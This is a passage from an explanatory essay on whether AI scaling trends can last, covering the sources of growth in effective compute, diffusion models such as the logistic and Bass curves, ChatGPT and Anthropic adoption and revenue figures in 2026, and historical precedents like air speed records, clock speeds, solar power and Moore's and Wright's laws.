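Belief can still distort the evidence in other ways. A team that expects a certain loss will probably look for a software fault if the result is too high, but may not look if it is on target. Companies can also leave their failures unpublished. Closed models present a more concrete problem, because their developers don't disclose training compute. In a table of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores. Anyone who includes such an estimate in a plot of scores against compute has assumed part of the relation the plot is supposed to test. The controlled experiments on loss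 don't have this problem, because the researchers knew how much compute they had used.

The feedback also works in reverse, because a poor product can interrupt the time trend even while the scaling law for loss holds. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded this as a disaster. The disappointment strengthened doubts inside AI companies about scaling, and GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT release being about a hundred times larger than the last. The complaint was about coding, and nobody reported that GPT-4.5's loss had missed the curve predicted for it.

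An essay published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people usually take fast-growing research spending in other sciences as a bad sign, because it suggests that each advance costs more than the last. This is partly true of AI even when models improve as a power law predicts. With the exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues use, each 10% reduction in the loss above the floor takes about twice the compute. Whether the extra compute is a good investment depends on what the lower loss is worth.

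### Better methods as a third source

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same loss. The 2022 change in how to divide compute between model size and data was a one-off gain of this kind. By the refitted formula, a model with Chinchilla's ratio of data to size needs about half of Gopher's compute to reach Gopher's loss.

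For the yearly rate, Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of 2.8 from Ho and colleagues (2024), which corresponds to a doubling about every eight months. Multiplying it by the fivefold growth in actual compute gives 14-fold growth in what they call effective compute. The logarithms now have three parts:

$$\ln 14 = \ln 1.4 + \ln 3.57 + \ln 2.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2.64 = 0.34 + 1.27 + 1.03$$

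Spending accounts for 48% of this total, better methods for 39% and cheaper hardware for 13%. The earlier figure of 79% was spending's share of the growth in compute, and about half is a better starting estimate of its share of the improvement in AI. Spending and hardware together come to 61%, which is reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate that scale produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade.

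The 2.8 is much less certain than the other factors because nobody can observe it directly. Models from different years differ in size, data and method, so an analyst has to decide how much of the improvement to credit to compute before calling the rest algorithmic. The split depends heavily on the exponent of the scaling law. With an exponent of 0.155, 14-fold growth in effective compute lowers the loss above the floor by about 34% a year. If an analyst observed that same fall but used the exponent of 0.178 implied by the refitted Chinchilla constants, she would conclude that effective compute had grown only tenfold. Dividing by five, she would then estimate algorithmic progress at 2.0 a year instead of 2.8. Compounded over five years, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than five.

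Falling prices suggest faster progress, but they reflect more than training efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Dividing out an annual hardware gain of 1.4 leaves a factor of 3.6 to 7. That factor still includes the effects of competition, which may lead sellers to cut their margins, and of the move to smaller models that are cheap to run because their developers spent more on training. Neither necessarily reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given loss.

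Better methods also depend partly on budgets. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew while its final training run shrank, and some of that money paid for experiments to find better methods. If more compute makes experiments more productive, part of the 39% also came from a decision to spend. None of these estimates separates the ideas researchers would have had anyway from those that required a large cluster.

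## How adoption produces exponential growth that later bends

Larger budgets produced most of the growth in training compute, and developers can't keep increasing them unless customers eventually pay for the results. Growth in the number of customers can look exponential for years and then slow, even when nothing is wrong with the product, because fewer people are left who might want it.

### Deriving the S-curve

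Suppose $K$ people could use a new product and $N$ of them already do. At first, each user brings in $r$ new users a year by recommending it. As the product spreads, more of the people who hear these recommendations already have it. If users talk to potential customers at random, only a fraction $1 - N/K$ of their recommendations can still produce a new user, so

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

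This equation describes the logistic curve, and $K$ is its ceiling. While $N$ is tiny compared with $K$, $1 - N/K$ is nearly 1 and the equation reduces to $dN/dt = rN$, which is exponential growth. When a tenth of the market has the product, the proportional growth rate is 10% lower than at the start, and halfway to the ceiling it is 50% lower. The inflection point is at $N = K/2$, where $N(1 - N/K)$ is largest.

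Now let $F = N/K$ be the share of the market reached. Solving the equation shows that the odds, $F/(1-F)$, grow by the same factor $e^r$ every year from start to finish. If the product starts with 1% of its market and the odds triple each year, adoption looks like this:

| Year | Share reached | Growth factor over the year | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | | |
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
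| 2 | 8.3% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 21% | 2.6 | 13 |
| 4 | 45% | 2.1 | 24 |
| 5 | 71% | 1.6 | 26 |
| 6 | 88% | 1.2 | 17 |
| 7 | 96% | 1.1 | 8 |

As in the epidemic example, the first two years are hard to distinguish from plain exponential growth. The growth factor falls from the beginning, but the yearly additions keep rising until year 5. In year 4, someone watching only the additions would think growth was still speeding up, although the growth factor had already dropped from 2.9 to 2.1.

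### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed in US states and smaller farming districts. Breeders make this seed by crossing inbred strains, and it yields about 15 to 20% more corn than ordinary seed. Griliches described each area's curve by when adoption began, how fast it grew and its ceiling, and asked why these differed so much between areas.

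Griliches's shorter account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), reports that farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. Much of the delay came from supply, because breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits. Once they began planting hybrids, farmers in Iowa also switched faster than those in Alabama. On Griliches's scale, an area with a speed of 1.00 takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its acreage in hybrids, and an area with a speed of 0.5 takes eight.

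The ceiling on adoption also differed by region. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100% of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt, and their share in the South was rising toward 70 to 80%. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, adoption had stopped at 30 to 60%, because hybrid seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

Griliches found that profit explained much of the variation in both the speed and ceiling of adoption. A gain of 15 to 20% means 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20. Farmers switched faster where yields were higher and where each farm grew more corn. Almost every farmer also began with a trial on part of his land, and a large gain is easier to notice in a small trial.

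These results make the word-of-mouth derivation less convincing than the good fit suggests. An S-curve can also arise if each farmer tests the seed for himself and those with most to gain switch first, so we can't infer the mechanism from the shape alone. Griliches later said that time was essentially exogenous in his logistic curve. The formula took the passage of time as given, and he needed the data on profit to explain why the curves differed between areas.

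The regional differences also show that saturation in one area doesn't mean national growth is ending. At a speed of 1.00, an area that reached 10% in 1936 would have passed 90% by about 1940. An observer there could have correctly concluded that local growth was ending, eight years before parts of the South had properly started. The national total is the sum of many S-curves with different starting dates, so it can keep growing long after the earliest ones have levelled off.

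### The Bass model

The plain logistic curve can't explain how a product gets its first user, because with $N = 0$ there is nobody to recommend it. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, added people who buy without being influenced by earlier buyers:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here $1 - F$ is the share of the market that hasn't bought yet. The chance that someone in that share buys in any short period has two parts. The coefficient $p$ represents independent decisions, for example after seeing an advertisement, and $qF$ represents imitation, which strengthens as more people own the product. With $p = 0$, the formula gives the logistic curve again.

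Take $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$ per year. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives $p + (q-p)F - qF^2$, which is largest when

$$F^* = \frac{q - p}{2q} = \frac{0.35}{0.76} = 0.46$$

Solving the equation for time puts this peak at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q} = \frac{\ln 12.7}{0.41} = 6.2 \text{ years}$$

The adoption rate therefore rises from 3% of the market per year at launch to a peak of 11% after about 6.2 years, when 46% of the market has the product. The product reaches 3.6% of the market after one year, 8.5% after two, 15% after three and 23% after four, so its yearly growth factor falls from 2.4 to 1.8 and then 1.5. It never has a long exponential phase, because independent buyers provide much of its early growth and their number doesn't increase as the product spreads.

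Other plausible values of $p$ and $q$ give quite a different curve. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* reports published averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for $p$ and 0.38 to 0.53 for $q$, with 0.001 and 0.51 as typical of developed countries. With those typical values, adoption peaks after 12.2 years. Between its fifth and eighth years, such a product grows by a fairly steady factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which is easy to mistake for lasting exponential growth.

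Bass tested the model on historical data for eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, though this is an easier test than predicting a peak that hasn't happened yet. *Diffusion of New Products* reports that the same pattern has recurred for many products and in many countries. That is good evidence that growth in first purchases bends, but the model assumes a fixed market size. *The Bass Model* defines that size as the number of customers in the target segment, all of whom eventually adopt. A fixed market size is the assumption most likely to fail for a product that changes every few months.

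### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI has published the number of people who use ChatGPT, its chatbot, in a given week since 2023. ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects the figures. Converting each increase to an annual rate gives:

| Period | Weekly users | Growth factor at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 million | 2.5 |
| August 2024 to end of March 2025 | 200 to 500 million | 4.8 |
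| End of March to October 2025 | 500 to 800 million | 2.6 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 1.4 |
| February to end of August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | 1.2 |

From March 2025 to August 2026, ChatGPT's weekly user count looks like an S-curve past its inflection point, but growth then sped up. A logistic curve fitted to the growth rates of that period would level off at little more than 1 billion users. In September, OpenAI announced over 1.2 billion at DevDay, its developer conference, according to Denar.mk's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*. ChatGPT had added about 200 million users in roughly a month, after taking six months to add the previous 100 million.

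The growth factor had also risen once before, from 2.5 to 4.8. In a logistic or Bass curve with a fixed ceiling and constant coefficients, the growth factor can only fall. So either the number of potential users grew during these years, or something made people start using the product faster.

These figures are rough because OpenAI usually announces round numbers that it has passed. The true count in August may have been well above 1 billion, which would make the September jump smaller. The imprecision matters less over a longer period. Weekly users grew by a factor of 1.5 from October 2025 to the autumn of 2026, compared with 3.2 in the year before. Growth has clearly slowed, though not smoothly. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that the figure was still "more than 1.2 billion" on 2 December.

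A weekly count also differs from the Bass model's count of first purchases. Someone who used to open ChatGPT twice a month and now opens it every week raises the weekly count without being a new user. This probably accounts for part of the growth. In June 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1 billion monthly users, only slightly more than its weekly figure in February. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) found that over time, people use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks.

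### Why revenue grew faster than users

A company's revenue is the number of users, times the share who pay, times what each paying user spends. The last two can keep rising after the number of users has levelled off.

The share of ChatGPT's users who pay has been rising. In February 2026 OpenAI had over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, or about 6.6% of its weekly users. By December more than 100 million people paid, or about 8.3%. OpenAI's revenue grew even faster, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Because weekly users grew by only half, revenue per weekly user roughly doubled. Some of that revenue comes from software companies that build on OpenAI's models and whose customers may never open ChatGPT.

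Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, depends even less on the number of its users. It disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $425 per customer, compared with about $8 per weekly user for OpenAI. The companies count both revenue and customers differently, but the gap is far too large to be explained by those differences alone.

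The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention rate was about 900% as of September 2026. This means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after subtracting those who left. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later. If the same ratio held for the 2025 quarter's customers, they would have supplied about $12.6 billion of the $17 billion, or about three quarters. Most of the growth would then have come from existing customer organisations, much as Iowa farmers tried hybrid seed on a few acres before planting it on the rest.

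The different measures therefore give very different growth rates for roughly the same period:

| Measure | From | To | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | 800 million, October 2025 | 1.2 billion, autumn 2026 | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT paying users | 59 million, February 2026 | 100 million, December 2026 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | about $3.5 billion, third quarter 2025 | $10 billion, third quarter 2026 | nearly 3 |
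| Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year | 950, September 2025 | 11,900, September 2026 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion, third quarter 2025 | $17 billion, third quarter 2026 | 12 |

The slowest of these measures would take about 20 months to double and the fastest a little over three months, so anyone who says that "AI adoption" is levelling off or exploding needs to say which measure they mean.

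Revenue growth can also slow. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and about 47% in the third, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Over a year, growth at the second quarter's rate would multiply revenue by 35, and growth at the third quarter's rate would multiply it by 4.7. The increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.9 billion in the second quarter to about $5.4 billion in the third, which would put Anthropic past the inflection point if its revenue followed a logistic curve.

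Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is nearing saturation. There are at least two other explanations for the slowdown. Anthropic says that customers want more than its chips can serve, in which case the slowdown may reflect a shortage of computers. Some customers may also have switched to OpenAI, which cut its prices, released new models and grew its revenue by nearly 50% that quarter.

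The next few quarters might show why Anthropic's growth slowed, though one quarter is not enough to tell. If Anthropic lacked capacity, growth should pick up as new data centres open. If it is running out of work that customers will pay for, the new chips will sit partly idle and prices will probably fall. If customers are switching to other developers, total revenue across developers should keep rising even while Anthropic's grows more slowly.

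### When the ceiling moves

Griliches wrote that the ceiling for hybrid corn was "not unique or constant". He expected it to change with better hybrids, an improved market for corn and large changes in acreage. Still, a constant ceiling fitted the data well for nearly all of his areas. That makes sense for corn, since a farmer can't plant hybrids on more than all of his land, and in good areas the first hybrids were already worth planting everywhere.

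AI is a less stable case. If a chatbot that only answers questions gains the ability to write and test programs, it also appeals to companies that pay programmers. Each new ability is a bit like a hybrid bred for a new district, because it attracts customers who previously had no good reason to buy. Lower prices also attract customers for whom the product wasn't worth the old price.

A growing ceiling changes the long-run behaviour of the curve. Suppose $K$ itself grows exponentially at a rate $k$ that is lower than $r$. Adoption then settles at a constant fraction $s$ of the ceiling and grows as fast as the ceiling does. Setting the growth rate $r(1-s)$ equal to $k$ gives

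$$s = 1 - \frac{k}{r}$$

If users would triple every year in an empty market ($r = 1.10$) and the ceiling rises by 20% a year ($k = 0.18$), then $s$ is 0.83. The number of users triples every year at first, then growth slows to 20% a year as the number settles at 83% of the ceiling. This slower growth is still exponential, but the number of users levels off if the ceiling stops rising.

There is some evidence that better models have raised the ceiling for AI. The two increases in ChatGPT's growth factor are hard to explain with a fixed ceiling. OpenAI also told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $50 billion in October and projected $70 billion by the end of the year. But OpenAI was raising money at the time, so it had a reason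 to link its growth to its newest model. It had also cut the prices of its cheaper models, and it said the cuts increased usage. These figures also don't separate revenue taken from competitors from revenue for work that nobody used AI for before, and only the latter raises the ceiling for the industry.

Better models don't always increase use, either. A person whose questions ChatGPT already answers well has little reason to use it more when the next version makes half as many mistakes. The value of the work also limits revenue, because a company won't knowingly pay more for an AI system than it gains from using it. A forecast of loss can't show whether the next model will bring in new customers, for the same reason that it can't reliably predict which new abilities will appear.

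### From revenue to training budgets

More customers bring in more revenue, and revenue can pay for the next training run. Anthropic's accounts show how loose this connection can be. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates how the company divided its computing costs between serving customers and everything else:

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
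|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14× |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

The company probably spent around $6 billion on training and research in the first half of 2026. If that spending had grown as fast as revenue, it would have been about $17 billion. In 2025 the company spent slightly more on training and research than it earned in total, so investors must have paid for much of it. A year later, this spending was only about 36% of revenue. The bottom row also includes research and everyday internal use, so nobody outside the company can tell how much went into training runs.

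A delay further weakens the connection between adoption and training compute. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it based its purchases for early 2026 on what it expected in late 2024 and early 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of today's. If adoption growth slowed now, most of the effect on training compute would come a year or more later.

Ordering capacity ahead of demand is risky when growth follows an S-curve. At the end of year 3, the product in the first table has 21% of its market and has grown by a factor of 2.6 over the past year. A company that assumes the same growth rate for another 18 months will prepare for 88% of the market. The curve gives 59%, so the company will have ordered about 50% more capacity than it needs. This mistake doesn't require an unexpected event, because the same curve produces both the fast growth and the slowdown.

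Anthropic has made such orders, and its updated prospectus lists purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, while revenue at the third quarter's pace comes to $68 billion a year. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that the company must pay for the contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the computers. It can leave some of the others, including one with SpaceXAI that either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its revenue also depends on a few decisions that no diffusion curve describes.

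Investors can cover the difference for a while. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic nearly covered its operating costs that quarter, losing $567 million. It had about $132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

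Such funding lets training budgets grow faster than revenue, but it also makes them depend on how investors expect adoption to change. A slowdown in adoption could lower budgets quickly if investors thought a plateau had begun, or hardly at all if they thought a better model would raise the ceiling on adoption again.

Compute also affects adoption. If Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, extra chips let it take on more customers, so its revenue depends partly on its computing budget. A chart in which revenue and compute rise together therefore can't show which one is causing the other to rise.

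Even developers with enough customers and willing investors will run into a limit on the supply of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% within five. Their growth then has to slow to the world's rate, unless the whole industry adds compute faster.

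## Comparing AI with earlier technologies

The supply of chips will eventually force the largest AI developers to slow down, but that argument doesn't establish when. To estimate a date, people often turn to earlier technologies. Sceptics cite aircraft, which stopped getting faster in the 1970s, and optimists cite transistors, which kept shrinking for half a century. Both are right about the history, but it's possible to find a precedent for almost any forecast.

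A good precedent concerns the same kind of quantity as the AI trend it is compared with. A processor's clock speed was one design choice among several, so it is more like a model's parameter count than a model's usefulness. Internet traffic and solar installation measure use, so they are better compared with ChatGPT's weekly users. Anyone who cites a precedent should also explain what kept it growing and consider whether AI depends on the same thing. Even then, a few famous cases can't show how often trends last, because people remember the ones that ended abruptly or lasted unusually long.

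| Trend | Growth | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Official air speed record, 1906–1965 | 41 to 3,332 km/h, about 8% a year | 3,530 km/h in 1976, unbeaten since |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest processors, 1971–2004 | 0.74 to 3,800 MHz, about 30% a year | about 6,200 MHz in 2024, or 2.5% a year |
| Internet traffic, late 1990s | claimed: 12.6-fold a year; actual: about twofold | kept growing, far below the claimed rate |
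| World solar capacity, 2010–2022 | 40 to over 1,000 gigawatts, about 31% a year | still growing |
| Transistors on a leading chip, 1971–2022 | 2,300 to 80 billion, about 41% a year | still growing |

### Two trends that stopped

The air speed record has stood since 1976, when the SR-71, an American spy plane, raised it by 6%. If the record had kept rising at its rate up to 1965, a pilot would have reached escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, around 1998.

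Physics made higher speeds expensive but not impossible. The X-15, a rocket plane, carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h with an air-breathing engine in 2004. Demand for higher speeds disappeared because airlines cared more about fuel and satellites took over much of the spying. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the ban didn't affect military aircraft, which are the fastest.

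Heat limited clock speeds. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors also needed less voltage, which limited the heat. By the early 2000s engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, power grows as the cube of the speed. A chip that runs 20% faster then gives off 73% more heat. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004 and, like its competitors, began putting several processors on one chip. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to call this a decision, though the companies had few attractive alternatives because of these physical limits.

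### A trend that hardly existed

In the late 1990s, executives, analysts and the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, checked it against the traffic data he could find. Traffic had grown roughly that fast for a while in 1995 and 1996, but otherwise it had about doubled each year. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16. Telecommunications companies laid fibre in expectation of the faster growth, and several went bankrupt when traffic grew at the slower rate.

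Demand for the internet was doubling every year, which is extremely fast, but the companies had built for a growth figure that few people had checked. AI has a similar weakness, because leading developers no longer publish their models' training compute, and the trend in it is based on outsiders' estimates.

### Two trends that outlasted the doubts

Solar power is the usual example of forecasters predicting a slowdown too early. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares actual installation with the projections in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (which the essay mistakenly credits to a "World Energy Organization"). Year after year, the agency projected that yearly installation would level off, but it kept rising. The agency describes its projections as scenarios based on existing policy, which excuses some of the error,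 but repeated errors in the same direction should have raised suspicion.

Falling costs and rising demand sustained solar's growth. Subsidies created the early market, larger factories lowered the price, and the lower price brought in customers who needed less subsidy. Solar also still has a lot of room to grow, since it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. Growth wasn't quite as steady as the essay suggests. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of solar data in which production grew by 37% in a typical year, but the range within one standard deviation of that was 12% to 68%.

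Transistor counts are the best-known exponential in technology. In 1965, Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time later lengthened to two years, with 18 months as an intermediate value. Over 20 years, doubling every year gives a count about 1,000 times higher than doubling every two years. Moore's law therefore has a reputation for lasting partly because people revised it.

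Keeping Moore's law going also took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so progress per researcher halved roughly every ten years. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, a factory becomes 32 times as expensive over 20 years, while the number of transistors on a chip grows about 1,000-fold. Chip makers could pay for this because their market grew enormously. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore depend on exponentially growing budgets, as it does for AI.

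The industry also used Moore's law as a target when planning its research and development. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and designs from many companies. If they all expect it in two years, each has a reason to be ready by then, and the chips are more likely to arrive on time. But the same industry also expected clock speeds to keep rising, and Intel thought the Pentium 4's design would eventually reach 10 gigahertz, which it never did. A shared expectation can help companies coordinate work that is physically possible and that customers will pay for, and belief in AI scaling laws probably can't do much more than that.

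### What a trend line reveals about its end

Narayanan and Kapoor base their warning about trend lines on aircraft and clock speeds. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies with the example of solar power that people can know a trend will eventually end without knowing when. Neither side thinks the end date can be read from the trend line, but they disagree about what to assume without one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard extrapolation as baseless speculation. Alexander thinks that a person who knows nothing else about a process should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law.

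In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted $T$ years has a $t/(T+t)$ chance of ending within the next $t$ years. He dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, so it is seven years old, and its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The historical cases don't settle whether the rule is any good. By 1965 the air speed record had been rising for 59 years, and the rule would have given a 16% chance that it would stop rising within another 11 years, which it did. In 1975 Moore's law was ten years old, and the rule would have given it a 17% chance of lasting another 50 years, which it roughly did. The rule spreads its probabilities so widely that neither result is strong evidence against it.

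A bigger weakness is that the result depends on the starting date. Counted from AlexNet in 2012, AI's trend is 14 years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. Counted from September 2024, when the present pace of Epoch AI's index began, it is two years old and the chance is 50%. All three dates are defensible, and the rule provides no way to choose among them.

Alexander prefers to forecast from an understanding of the process, which can sometimes reveal that a trend is about to end. The chart of clock speeds may have given no sign that their growth would stop, but rising heat did. In 2001 Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that processors were on course to reach the power density of a nuclear reactor within a few years. A forecaster who tracked how much heat each further gain in speed would produce had a reasonable chance of predicting that the growth would end. For AI, the equivalent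 is to track developers' spending, revenue and access to chips alongside capabilities.

### Whether time or production lowers costs

Solar panels and transistors became cheaper while manufacturers made more and more of them. Theodore Wright had noticed a regular pattern of this kind in 1936, when he studied the cost of building aeroplanes. If $Z$ is the total number of units ever made and $c$ is the cost of one more, Wright's law, or the experience curve, is

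$$c = c_0\left(\frac{Z}{Z_0}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where $c_0$ and $Z_0$ are the starting values. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same share, $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. Like a scaling law, this formula contains no dates.

Moore's law, in its general form, does contain them, because it describes a cost that falls by a fixed percentage every year. In 1979 Devendra Sahal showed how the two fit together. If cumulative production grows exponentially, $Z = Z_0e^{rt}$, then

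$$c = c_0\,e^{-\alpha r t}$$

and the cost falls exponentially in time, at a rate equal to the experience exponent times the growth rate of production. The same algebra turns a power law for loss and exponential growth in compute into a steady fall in loss.

Lafond and colleagues estimated all three numbers separately for 51 products and technologies. For solar modules, $\alpha$ was 0.380 and $r$ was 0.318, so the cost should have fallen at a rate of 0.121 a year, which matches the measured rate. In percentage terms, cumulative production grew by 37% a year, each doubling cut the cost by 23%, and the cost fell by about 11% a year. For transistors, $\alpha$ was 0.849 and $r$ was 0.582, so the cost should have fallen at a rate of 0.494 a year, and the measured rate was 0.498.

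This agreement is less informative than it looks. Suppose cost also falls at a rate $b$ for reasons unrelated to how many units anyone makes, such as discoveries in other industries. The total rate of decline is then $b + \alpha r$. The solar data give this total as 0.121 and $r$ as 0.318, but many combinations of $b$ and $\alpha$ add up to the same total. Here are three of them, with the cost ten years later for a module that costs $1 today:

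| What lowered the cost | $\alpha$ | $b$ | Production growth continues | Growth rate of cumulative production halves | Production stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 0.380 | 0 | $0.30 | $0.55 | $1.00 |
| Half and half | 0.190 | 0.0605 | $0.30 | $0.40 | $0.55 |
| Outside progress only | 0 | 0.121 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

All three explanations fit the past equally well, and they make the same predictions as long as production keeps growing at its old rate. Their predictions differ only if that rate changes, which is when a forecaster most needs to know which explanation is right. More years of the same steady growth wouldn't help distinguish them, because cumulative production would still rise in step with time.

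Falling costs can cause production to rise, because lower prices attract more buyers. This would happen even if nobody learned anything from making the product. A fitted exponent can also greatly overstate the effect of experience. Milk's exponent of 2.591 implies that each doubling of cumulative production makes dairy farming about six times as efficient. But cumulative milk production grew only 0.7% a year, so one doubling takes about a century, and the exponent includes the effects of everything else that changed on farms in that time.

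To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need a period when production didn't grow exponentially. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American arms production during the Second World War. The military bought what it needed for the war with little regard to price, and its orders rose steeply and then fell. Ford began making one armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut output sharply the next spring. The labour needed per car kept falling more or less throughout. Drawing on 152 monthly series on labour productivity, and on cost data for more than 500 products, the researchers attributed about half of the decline in cost to experience and half to the passage of time.

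That matches the middle row of the table, though the even split is an average across products, and costs responded strongly to experience for some and hardly at all for others. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed. The wartime data also can't show whether workers learned on the job or companies did more research as they produced more.

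Some researchers give time a larger role. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats long-term exponential improvement as fundamental and independent of measures of effort such as the number of patents, though patents measure effort rather poorly. Because chip research and chip density both grew roughly exponentially, the 18-fold rise in research can't show what would have happened with a constant number of researchers.

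Researchers avoid this problem when measuring the scaling law for loss, because they can train small and large models in the same month. The problem remains for the yearly gains from better AI methods, because those gains came while research budgets were growing fast.

### Forecasting dozens of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory. For each year in the data, they fitted the formulas to earlier years only and checked the forecasts against later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, as Sahal's argument requires.

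A formula that combined time with experience fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. This isn't surprising given the table above. When two causes rise together, a fit can divide their effect between them almost arbitrarily, and a wrong division can lead to bad forecasts.

Errors grew considerably the further ahead the forecasts went. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five. Differences between technologies affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of forecasting formula.

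Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly proportional to

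$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

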